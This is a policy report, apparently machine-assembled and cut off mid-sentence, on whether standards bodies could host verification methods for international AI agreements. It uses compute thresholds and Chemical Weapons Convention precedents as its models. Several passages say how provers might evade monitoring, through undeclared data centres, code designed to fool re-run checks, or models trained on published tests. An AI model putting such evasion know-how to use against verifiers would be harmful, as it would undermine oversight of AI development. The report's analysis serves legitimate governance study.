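# Standards bodies as hosts for the verification methods of international AI agreements

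## What verifying an AI agreement requires and what standards bodies do

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit states to limit, test or disclose some of the AI work in their territory. Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it promised. The checkers need methods that all sides accept beforehand for counting the computing power that went into a model, testing what the model can do, and deciding how far to trust a signed report that a chip produces about its own activity.

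Standards bodies write technical documents through committees, under published rules. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Their committees produced the specifications for shipping containers, Wi-Fi and the basic protocols of the internet, often with engineers from rival countries working together. The question for this report is whether they could also draft, publish and maintain the methods for checking an AI agreement.

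### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided on an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre. Xi made a state visit to Washington that September. According to the Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and open a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained what would count as an incident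 or what each government would have to tell the other.

The two governments do not even use the same name for the subject. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", and four days after the visit Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. The Chinese list has "AI" throughout. (This is probably more about branding than substance, but people who hope to see the same governments agree on what a "training run" is may want to take note.)

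Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the APEC leaders that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States would not let regulation stifle it. He opposed "robust" regulation according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), but "globalist" regulation according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Opposing only "robust" regulation might leave room for a light international agreement, and the "globalist" wording seems to leave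 less. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved after the meeting.

The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The pre-summit volume, Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), lists "super intelligence" under innovation and emphasises supporting it.

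So neither government has accepted a limit that anyone could verify. That is a reason to do the technical work early, because two presidents can agree on a number quickly, but laboratories that distrust each other usually need years to develop a procedure they will both follow.

### One rule, from definition to verdict

Negotiators could plausibly write a rule such as "no training run above 10^26 FLOP without prior testing." A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. In training, a developer builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using a very large amount of data.

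The rule is not yet precise, because it doesn't define which computation counts or what makes up a single training run. Developers usually train a model on general material and then train it further on something narrower, and they abandon some attempts along the way. The rule needs to specify whether the abandoned attempts count, and whether to include computation that an older model used to generate training data for the new one. It also needs to specify whether a developer who stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, tests nothing, and resumes a month later from the saved weights has done one run or two. Each of these choices changes the effective limit, even if the number in the treaty stays the same. "Testing" needs a definition as well, covering which tests are required, who runs them, and what happens if the model does badly.

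Once the terms are defined, the developer (or its government) has to declare the training run. A useful declaration identifies the computers, the dates, the resulting model and the test results in a shared format. Without that format, a verifier ends up comparing figures that measure different things.

Then comes the measurement. A simple estimate of the computation in a run is

number of chips × maximum rate per chip × utilization × time,

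where utilization is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate that the work achieves. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, each with a maximum rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 30 days. At full speed they would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Real training runs well below full speed. At 40 percent utilization the total is 1.04 × 10^26, above the threshold. At 35 percent it is 0.91 × 10^26, below it. Two honest engineers who disagree by five percentage points about utilization would put the same run on opposite sides of the line.

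Measuring a declared run accurately also does not reveal undeclared ones. Somebody has to look for unexplained activity in known data centres, and for data centres that nobody has reported. Somebody also has to decide whether a developer has broken the rule, which is unclear if the best estimate is 1.04 × 10^26 and the method is accurate to within 10 percent. More careful measurement would reduce the doubt, but the parties would still have to decide how certain they must be before they accuse each other of cheating.

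### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns this sort of reasoning into a general framework, using two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the company or government whose compliance is in question, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. The prover confidentially declares what large computing facilities it owns and what it uses them for. The verifier then tries to establish four claims, which the table applies to the 10^26 rule.

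| What the verifier has to establish | The kind of cheating it guards against |
|---|---|
| The prover described its declared computing accurately (subgoal 1.A) | A developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used 2 × 10^26 |
| The declared computing meets the rules (1.B) | A developer honestly reports a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and hopes nobody notices that the tests are missing |
| Declared facilities did no large undeclared work (2.A) | A data centre reports four months of answering customers' questions, and spends two of them on training |
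| No large undeclared facilities exist (2.B) | The training takes place somewhere that nobody reported |

If all four claims are true, no large violation can remain. In practice the verifier will have only some degree of confidence in each claim, and a prover who wants to cheat will target the claim that is easiest to fake. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it through the weakest of the four claims. A method that counts FLOP to within 1 percent therefore adds very little to an agreement whose parties cannot find each other's hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a prover spreads a violation across several categories, with a little in each. Setting the threshold for each category at, say, half the overall limit would help.

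Under this approach, called compute accounting, the verifier checks that permitted, declared activities explain all use of large AI computing facilities. Baker and colleagues focus on chips because large collections of specialized chips are easier to find and account for than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little physical space to track. The framework therefore covers work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and does not claim to cover anything much smaller.

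They propose six "layers" of verification, largely separate sets of tools that could each in principle check all four claims. One layer is built into the AI chips. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make the chip keep signed records of its work. Another layer uses network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier could compare it with the declared workload. A third uses analog sensors such as power meters. The verifier would use their readings to estimate how much computing took place, re-run samples of the declared work on trusted machines, and check whether the declared work accounts for the total. The remaining layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

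These layers are at different stages of readiness. The ones that depend on people could start with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal or good at lying those accomplices are. The hardware layers could give much firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them for now, and they say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Their assessment rests on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, so it is best read as a description of plausible designs and their known problems.

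Some of those problems look like work for a standards committee. One is to estimate, from a description of an AI workload and the machines it runs on, what utilization it should reach and how much power it should draw. (In the example above, this is the difference between 35 and 40 percent.) Once researchers know how to do that, somebody has to write the procedure down so that an American and a Chinese laboratory get the same answer. Other problems, such as detecting code a prover has designed to fool the re-run, still need research before a committee has a solution to standardize. Committees would have least to offer on intelligence gathering, where a state may prefer to keep its methods secret.

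Baker and colleagues do not try to answer two questions that bear heavily on the role of standards bodies: which organizations should carry out the verification, and which technical rules would reduce the danger. The second question matters because a model could still be dangerous even if a verifier confirmed beyond doubt that it used fewer than 10^26 FLOP.

### What states could verify today

The other main survey of the field is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Oxford. Its main finding is that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement today, but the details are less encouraging for a rule like the one on training runs. The report sorts possible agreements into five families and rates one or two examples from each, first assuming that states start now and then assuming that they have already made five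 years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
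| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that a state that hands over knowledge or chips must be willing to tolerate the risk of misuse. The 10^26 rule belongs in the row on data centres, so it cannot be verified today but could be after the effort. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme for this effort, in which states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by each side, to run the tests without exposing anyone's secrets.

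Satellites and spies can reveal that a state is putting up a large building and supplying it with a lot of electricity, but Harack and colleagues judge that they cannot reliably show what the computers inside are calculating. The verifier needs the prover's cooperation to find that out. Both sides must first accept a procedure, because the prover will want to know exactly what the verifier can learn from its equipment before letting that equipment into the building.

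The two surveys agree that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, and that the hardware is not ready. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI verification, is an author of both. The surveys differ on what the verifier should plan for. Baker and colleagues concentrate on large quantities of computing under one owner's control, including chips spread over many sites. Harack and colleagues assume the worst about the technology, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right to plan for that, an agreement has to cover small facilities, and its verification methods have to work there as well as at giant sites.

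### What a standard is, and who writes one

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use and has been approved by consensus by a recognized body. Consensus here means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantive point. It doesn't require unanimity, and many bodies also hold a vote.

Some standards define vocabulary, some specify how a product must behave, and others describe how an organization should manage itself. Measurement standards matter most for the 10^26 rule. These are written procedures that different people can follow to measure the same quantity with a stated uncertainty. Vocabulary standards would matter too, as in the case of the developer who stops at 9 × 10^25 and resumes a month later.

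The five organizations differ mainly in who takes part:

- **ISO** is a non-governmental federation of national standards organizations, one for each member country. It covers most subjects outside electrical engineering and telecommunications.
- **IEC** has a similar national structure and covers electrical and electronic technology. It shares a committee on information technology with ISO, and that committee has a subcommittee for AI.
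- **ITU** is a United Nations agency, so its members are states, though companies and universities can join in its technical work. It writes recommendations for telecommunications.
- **IEEE** is a professional association of engineers. Individuals and companies develop its standards, which include Wi-Fi and the most widely used rules for computer arithmetic on decimal numbers, the very operations that a FLOP count adds up.
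- **IETF** has no formal membership. Engineers take part as individuals, largely over public mailing lists, and write the protocols that let computers on the internet exchange data.

Governments represent themselves in ITU, but they have no seats in the IETF, where their engineers have to persuade other engineers. These differences lead to different voting rules, which matter a great deal in choosing a host.

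The standards these bodies publish are voluntary until a law, contract or treaty cites them, after which ignoring them can have legal consequences. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure by requiring member states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where those exist and suit the purpose.

The standards system also already separates writing a standard from checking whether anyone meets it. ISO, for example, does not certify products. Independent laboratories and auditors do the testing, inspection and certification, together called conformity assessment. Other organizations check whether those laboratories are competent, which is called accreditation.

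### Hosting a method without running the agreement

An AI agreement could separate the roles in the same way. Governments would choose the limit, 10^26 or some other number, because the choice involves security and money, and a committee of engineers has no authority to make it. A standards body would host the method for counting. Inspectors or laboratories would apply the method to a particular data centre. A verification agency or the parties would decide whether the result is a violation and how to respond.

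Nuclear verification already separates some of these jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states are complying, but Baker and colleagues note that it mainly refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, primarily through the United Nations Security Council. Making a standards body responsible for the verification methods would separate one more job.

There is a decent practical case for using standards bodies. They already have committees and procedures for handling objections and revising old documents, and a government that distrusts its rival's laboratory may still accept a method that its own engineers helped to write. But openness, which is much of the appeal, can work against verification. Baker and colleagues observe that cheating on tests of AI models becomes easier when the prover sees more of the tests, and a published standard makes them visible to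 everyone.

The limit and the method are harder to separate than they sound. Suppose a government argues for a threshold higher than 10^26 and loses. Its engineers can then propose to the committee, on respectable technical grounds, that computation used to generate training data should not count. If the committee agrees, developers can do considerably more computing under the same treaty, and the treaty's negotiators may not find out until the first declarations come in.

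## Deciding which parts to hand over: the example of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans states from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks whether they comply. Much of what its inspectors examine is legal. Ink makers use thiodiglycol as a solvent, but it is also a raw material for mustard gas, much as a data centre could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. So the OPCW needs definitions, quantities and laboratory methods that rival governments will accept. Some are in the treaty, and some come from later decisions by member states. The OPCW produces others itself and takes a few from outside, including two standards from ISO and IEC.

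### What the treaty fixes

The treaty sorts the chemicals subject to routine checks into three "schedules". Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, which falls between them. The schedules are in an annex, but the annexes bind states just as the main articles do, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

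The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also sets the quantities. A government must declare any plant site that handled more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in any of the previous three calendar years, or that expects to in the next one. The threshold is 100 kilograms for most of the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2 (part A of the list) and one kilogram for those marked with an asterisk. Routine inspections begin at ten times these amounts.

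The gap between the thresholds for declaration and inspection is worth copying. Suppose an AI agreement required developers to declare runs of 10^25 FLOP or more and required tests at 10^26. A developer who stopped a run at 9 × 10^25 would already have declared the machines and dates, so the verifier would know which run to watch if the developer resumed it a month later. The three-year window helps in a similar way, since a plant can't leave the system by pausing for a year.

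The treaty also specifies inspection rights in detail. At a Schedule 2 site, the OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice, can stay no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to an extension, and can inspect at most twice a year. Inspectors choose what to look at. They can read records and interview staff, with a representative of the host government present. A separate agreement for each plant, based on a common model, usually settles the local details.

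### What member states approve and what the OPCW maintains

The negotiators left many decisions for later. Under the general rules in the same *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Conference of the States Parties, a yearly meeting of all members, approves the list of equipment that inspectors may bring and the guidelines for the inspection manual. The OPCW's staff, called the Technical Secretariat, then write the detailed procedures. The equipment list that the Conference adopted came with technical specifications and common criteria for evaluating each item. The staff can propose changes, as in the late 1990s, when the OPCW's Director-General sent member states a set of additions that included monitoring equipment to make inspections cheaper.

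Governments pay this much attention to equipment because the host has reason to fear that an instrument will collect secrets, and the inspectors have reason to fear that the host will tamper with it. So the OPCW keeps custody of the equipment, calibrates it and protects it against alteration, while the host may check each item against its approved description at the border and turn away anything that doesn't match. Anyone installing network taps or power meters in a foreign data centre will need to address the same two fears.

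The OPCW also maintains its own reference data, a collection of chemical fingerprints called the OPCW Central Analytical Database. A mass spectrometer, for example, breaks a substance into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, and a chemist can compare the resulting pattern with one on file. Laboratories submit new data to a Validation Group of experts. According to the OPCW (2025), the data should arrive at least six weeks before a meeting so that evaluators can confirm that they are technically valid and the group can recommend them for the database. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* records that the group held its 62nd meeting in September 2026. The work is ongoing, and adding a fingerprint doesn't require a treaty amendment.

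### What comes from outside

The OPCW leaves some fingerprints for others to collect. At a meeting in 2026, the Validation Group examined about 50 chemical relatives of the tear gas CS and decided not to pursue them because a library from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already had the data (OPCW, 2026). A laboratory in Moscow or Beijing would have to rely on a US government agency to look up one of these substances. The arrangement seems to be routine, because an OPCW online course teaches the OPCW and NIST databases in the same module (OPCW, 2026).

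The more important standard that the OPCW borrowed is ISO/IEC 17025, which sets general requirements for the competence of testing laboratories, such as trained staff, calibrated instruments, validated methods and proper records. It contains nothing specific to nerve agents, and a laboratory that tests drinking water can hold the same accreditation. The treaty does not cite the standard. It makes the Director-General responsible for certifying laboratories and overseeing their procedures, and member states later added further requirements, including this standard. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) specifies the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 "or equivalent". This lets the OPCW follow new editions without reopening the treaty.

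The chemical weapons example only partly supports having a standards body host verification methods. ISO and IEC set general competence requirements for laboratories, but the OPCW controls the sampling procedures, much of the reference data and the grading rules. One plausible reason is that hardly anyone else needs a procedure for finding mustard gas residues at a suspect site. However, domestic regulators and companies that buy computing could also use an agreed method for counting FLOP, so a committee on that subject could probably attract engineers even without a treaty.

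### Following a sample

Suppose inspectors want to know what is in a tank at a plant that declares thiodiglycol. A representative of the plant or the host government takes a sample while the inspectors watch, though the inspectors can take it themselves if the host agreed in advance. The OPCW's procedure is to divide the sample into eight portions. One goes to the host government as a reference, two are for analysis on site, and five stay in reserve.

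The inspectors analyze samples on site where possible, using their approved equipment, and the host may be present. If the team leader recommends further analysis, the Director-General can send portions of the samples to at least two OPCW-designated laboratories. The containers travel under seal, with a written chain of custody that records everyone who has held them. According to the OPCW's page *Designated Laboratories*, the organization does not disclose which laboratories contribute to a given case. Afterwards the laboratories return unused material to the OPCW, and the inspection report describes their equipment and methods as well as their results.

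These precautions are designed to answer later accusations. A government that thinks the inspectors contaminated the sample can test its own portion. If it thinks one laboratory was careless or hostile, it has to explain why another got the same result.

The laboratories identify chemicals but don't rule on violations. The Secretariat compiles their findings. If it cannot clear up its doubts with the government concerned, or if the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General has to inform the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. A laboratory can therefore report an awkward result without having to accuse a government of breaking a treaty.

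### How laboratories earn and lose their place

Accreditation gives some assurance that a laboratory is well run. The OPCW uses proficiency tests to find out whether a laboratory can identify the right chemicals. In these tests, laboratories analyse prepared samples whose contents only the organizers know. Laboratories must report their results within 15 days of first opening the samples, according to a British government scientist in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

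The OPCW (2026) ran the 58th test from October 2025 to March 2026. The organizers added seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol, and graded 25 regular participants as follows.

| Grade | What the laboratory had to do | Laboratories |
|---|---|---:|
| A | Report all seven chemicals, with sufficient data for each | 12 |
| B | Do this for six of the seven | 8 |
| C | Identify more chemicals than it missed | 3 |
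| D | Identify less than half | 2 |

The phrase "with sufficient data" matters a lot. Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals and still got a D, because its data were not good enough to support any of the identifications. Five of the eight Bs came from insufficient data on the same substance. An AI laboratory that correctly reported that a model was harmless, but couldn't show how it had checked, would deserve similar treatment.

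A laboratory that makes an error must report the cause and the remedy to the OPCW before it may take the next test. To hold a designation, it needs accreditation, participation in at least three of the last five tests, and either three As or two As and a B in its latest three. It must normally take part in a test at least once per calendar year. After a bad result, the OPCW may suspend or withdraw the designation. Either way, the laboratory receives no more real samples until it regains its standing.

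On 23 March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were temporarily suspended. The four are presumably one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, since only those laboratories' published grades fall short of the rule. The Japanese laboratory's last three grades were C, C and B, so even with straight As it will need two more tests before its latest three are B, A and A.

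China, Russia and the United States have two designated laboratories each, and Iran has one. The laboratories also grade one another's work. In an earlier test, a Chinese military laboratory evaluated the reports of 22 laboratories, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. In the 58th test, a South Korean laboratory helped to prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the answers. Participants then had two weeks to comment on their results. The OPCW's own laboratory also has to meet an outside standard, ISO/IEC 17043, which covers organizers of proficiency tests. The Dutch accreditation council accredits it under that standard to run the tests.

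A different approach would be to look for neutral verifiers. *AI needs trust*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a country with no frontier AI laboratories would be more credible, because it has no companies to favour and no advanced programme that could use a rival's secrets. The OPCW instead lets in the countries with the most at stake and protects itself with blind tests, duplicate analysis and undisclosed assignments, so it doesn't need to trust any single laboratory very much. But this requires a fairly large pool of competent laboratories, and it might be years before two dozen countries have one that can properly test a frontier model.

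New kinds of test also take years to establish. The OPCW has run exercises on biotoxins (poisons made by living things, such as ricin) since 2016. In 2026 it was still reporting results from a trial proficiency test, its second (OPCW, 2026), and it still designates laboratories only for environmental and biomedical samples. If an AI agreement took ten years to introduce its first official test of a new capability, it would be testing for the wrong capability by the time the test was ready.

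### Answers without the secrets

A chemical company has good reasons to keep its recipes from inspectors, and a government may have stronger reasons to keep them out of a military site. The treaty addresses this mainly through *managed access*, in which inspectors negotiate with the inspected country over how much they can see.

The most detailed rules cover challenge inspections, in which one state can demand an inspection at any site in another, declared or not. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real confrontation. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. In return, it must make every reasonable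 effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspicion, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Managed access can also apply at routine inspections, when inspectors ask to see parts of a Schedule 2 site beyond the declared plant and no facility agreement covers such access.

One permitted restriction is especially relevant to AI. The host may limit the analysis of a sample to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. A full analysis of our tank could reveal the company's other ingredients, which the OPCW doesn't need to know. Software can enforce the limit by comparing the instrument's full measurements with a library of listed chemicals and showing inspectors only the matches. This is an *information barrier*, an arrangement that gives inspectors an agreed answer without revealing the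 secret data behind it.

Such software can recognize only the chemicals in its library, so "no match" can mean that the tank contains nothing suspicious or that it contains something nobody has put on file. The host also wants to be sure that the program doesn't store the full measurements, while the inspectors want to be sure that it doesn't suppress a match. An AI version might report only whether a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and keep the code and data hidden. Both governments would have to examine that program closely, and it would be much more complicated than a lookup in a chemical library.

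### Twelve years to define a mixture

Factories often handle scheduled chemicals in mixtures. The treaty's negotiators wrote that governments generally need not declare mixtures with a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 chemical, unless its quantity and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. They left the Conference to decide what counted as low.

The Conference dealt with the less dangerous part of Schedule 2, and with Schedule 3, in May 2000. The more dangerous part, 2A, took much longer. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported its technical considerations in February 2001. In April 2008 a review conference noted "with concern" that the issue was still open. Member states adopted the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) in December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect and almost nine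 after the board had reported.

Under the guidelines, a government need not declare a mixture that contains 1 percent or less of the chemical. Between 1 and 10 percent, it need not declare the mixture if the yearly amount is below the level at which inspections begin. Above 10 percent, the ordinary thresholds apply.

Suppose a factory processes 50 tonnes of liquid a year, containing a chemical with the usual 2A thresholds of 100 kilograms for declarations and one tonne for inspections. At a concentration of 1.5 percent, the liquid contains 750 kilograms of the chemical. This is well above the declaration threshold, but the factory is exempt because the amount is less than a tonne. At 3 percent, the liquid contains 1.5 tonnes, and the government has to declare it. A factory that processes 10,000 tonnes of liquid at exactly 1 percent is exempt even though it handles 100 tonnes of the chemical,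 a thousand times the declaration threshold.

That result may be justified, since recovering a chemical from a dilute mixture takes work. But chemists can't find the right cut-off by measuring more carefully, because the cut-off also determines which factories have to file declarations and admit inspectors. The guidelines mention "economic and administrative implications" for states. One of the 2A chemicals, PFIB, is a poisonous gas that forms as a by-product when manufacturers make the ingredients of non-stick plastics, so a government might care about the exact percentage.

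Some states were slow to implement the guidelines after they were adopted in 2009, and a review conference in 2013 urged them to hurry up. In July 2025 the OPCW's staff were still asking governments, in the *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), whether they had implemented the guidelines and, if not, whether they expected to do so in 2026.

An AI agreement would have many such mixtures. Negotiators might exempt small preliminary runs, or ignore the computation used to generate training data if it was less than some percentage of the total. If they can't agree on the percentage, they might pass the problem to a committee of engineers at a standards body. That could be quicker, because many standards bodies can settle a question by vote. But national governments would still have to write the result into their laws, and many were slow to do that even with a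 number they had chosen themselves. A committee could usefully work out how to measure the share and how many runs each possible cut-off would exempt. Governments should set the cut-off itself, for the same reasons that they should set a limit like 10^26.

### The AI counterparts

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that can be checked. The chemical treaty did this by turning "no chemical weapons" into lists of chemicals, quantities in kilograms and samples to test. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of detecting violations, including inspections of data centres and developers, and chips that report unauthorized use. The table matches the parts of the chemical system to such methods and suggests who should be responsible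 for each part.

| Part of the system | Chemical weapons | AI counterpart | Who should probably be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Schedules and quantities in the treaty | A compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP | Governments |
| Borderline cases | Mixture limits from the Conference | Which computation counts toward a training run | Governments, with technical advice from a standards body |
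| Access | Inspection rights and managed access in the treaty | Visits to data centres and developers, with limits on what inspectors see | Governments |
| Equipment | A list that the Conference approves | Power meters, network taps, reports from chips | Governments, using a standards body's specifications |
| Methods | The OPCW's procedures and database | Procedures for counting FLOP and testing models | A standards body for public methods, a verification agency for secret test material |
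| Competence | ISO/IEC 17025 and 17043, accreditation, OPCW proficiency tests | The same general standards, with new proficiency tests for AI laboratories | Standards bodies and accreditors, with the agency running the tests |
| Verdicts | The Executive Council and the Conference | Deciding whether a party broke the rule | The agency or the parties |

The comparison is weakest for methods, because a chemical has a fixed identity. Thiodiglycol has the same structure in every country as it had in 1997, so a good fingerprint from that year can still be used to identify it. The lists of chemicals, called schedules, also change slowly. The OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* incorporates one set of changes to them, which took effect in June 2020 and added Novichok nerve agents. The Director-General had evaluated one of the proposals by December 2018, according to the decision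 text from the Government of Canada, so the process took at least a year and a half. States could tolerate the wait because the treaty's basic ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.

AI models are much less stable. A developer can change what a model does by training it a little more, or by connecting it to new tools without changing the weights, and the same model may answer the same question differently on a second try. A test result therefore applies only to one version in one set-up, and somebody has to specify how large a change requires a new test. Each generation of chips also brings new number formats and maximum rates, so a method for counting FLOP has to be updated to match.

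The OPCW can also publish the names of the seven chemicals from its last test, because publishing a chemical's name doesn't change its properties. AI models can be trained on published tests, so an AI test library would need secret material and frequent replacements. This fits poorly with the usual practice of revising a standard every few years.

AI is easier in a few ways. Chemical samples run out and degrade, but a model can be copied exactly, so the verifier could in principle give every laboratory a copy. Developers would object, since a copy contains most of their secrets. Proficiency tests could also work well for counting computation. An organizer could run a training job of known size, give the laboratories only the records that a verifier would normally get, and grade their estimates of the total. American and Chinese laboratories could try this before their governments agree on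 any limit, and find out whether their estimates put the same run on the same side of 10^26 operations.

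## Choosing the body: membership, voting rules, speed and secrecy

Chemical weapons verification suggests that a standards body could host the public verification methods, such as one for counting FLOP that any laboratory can read and follow. Several organizations could do this, and they differ in who votes, how long they take to approve a method, and how they treat secrets. The voting rules matter most, because a method is of little use if either the United States or China rejects it.

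### The candidates

The most obvious candidate is ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee on information technology that ISO and IEC share. Its subcommittee SC 42 covers AI, and SC 27 covers security. ITU-T is the branch of ITU that writes telecommunications standards. The Trusted Computing Group, one of many industry consortia, writes specifications for security chips. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) is a treaty organization that harmonizes the rules for measuring instruments such as shop scales and fuel pumps. (China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.)

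The agreement could instead create its own technical secretariat. Scher and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training.

| Body | Who decides | United States and China | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
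| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | National standards bodies, one vote per country | Both take part | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| ITU-T | Governments, with companies contributing | Both are members | For texts with policy implications, no government at the meeting opposed |
| IEEE | Individuals or companies that join the ballot | Engineers and companies from both | 75 percent of ballots returned, and 75 percent of votes in favour |
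| IETF | Individual engineers | Engineers from both | "Rough consensus", without formal votes |
| Trusted Computing Group | Member companies | Companies from both | The consortium's own rules |
| OIML | Governments | Both are members | Four-fifths of the votes cast in its governing committee |
| Treaty secretariat | Parties to the agreement | Both, if they join | Whatever the negotiators choose |

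| Body | Time to publication | Patents | Secret material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | Up to about three years, sometimes four | Holders offer licences on reasonable terms | Unsuitable, since drafts go to every national body |
| ITU-T | Drafting time varies, and approval can then take a few months | Same policy as ISO and IEC | Unsuitable, since all members can see drafts |
| IEEE | Up to four years before a project needs an extension | IEEE asks holders for licensing assurances | Unsuitable |
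| IETF | Often several years | Participants disclose patents they know of | Impossible, since drafts are public |
| Trusted Computing Group | No general deadline | Members offer licences on reasonable terms | Members can keep drafts among themselves |
| OIML | Often several years | Rarely an issue, since it mostly sets performance requirements | Unsuitable |
| Treaty secretariat | Set by the parties | The parties could require licences | Possible, if the parties design it that way |

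### Who sits on the ISO and IEC committees

American and Chinese engineers already work together in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. An early SC 42 membership list includes both countries' standards bodies, and Russia's, as participating members, which have a duty to vote. According to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating and 26 observing members by September 2025. It had published 40 documents, was working on 61 more, and could draw on over 800 experts.

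The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat, and the chair, Wael Diab, who is American, will serve until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The working group on computational approaches, which is probably the closest match for counting FLOP, had a Chinese convenor, Ning Sun, when ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed the officers. An American chair and a Chinese convenor would be a decent start for a method that both countries have to trust.

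That working group plans to write a specification on the efficiency of model training, which seems useful for estimating utilization. Its plans also list "potential AGI related topic etc." as five or more years away. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) This timeline may discourage anyone hoping for an early standard on very advanced AI.

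SC 27 is older, has a German secretariat, and had 49 participating members in 2021 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, *Business Plan*, 2022). Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 27001, covers information security management. One of its working groups was drafting documents on the security evaluation of AI functions and on physically unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny random variations from manufacturing (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026). Negotiators who chose JTC 1 could assign work on signed chip reports to SC 27 and work on counting and testing to SC 42.

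### An ISO ballot, worked through

Under the *Directives, Part 1* that ISO/IEC (2026) issued, every national body may vote on a committee's main draft, even if it has never joined the committee. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

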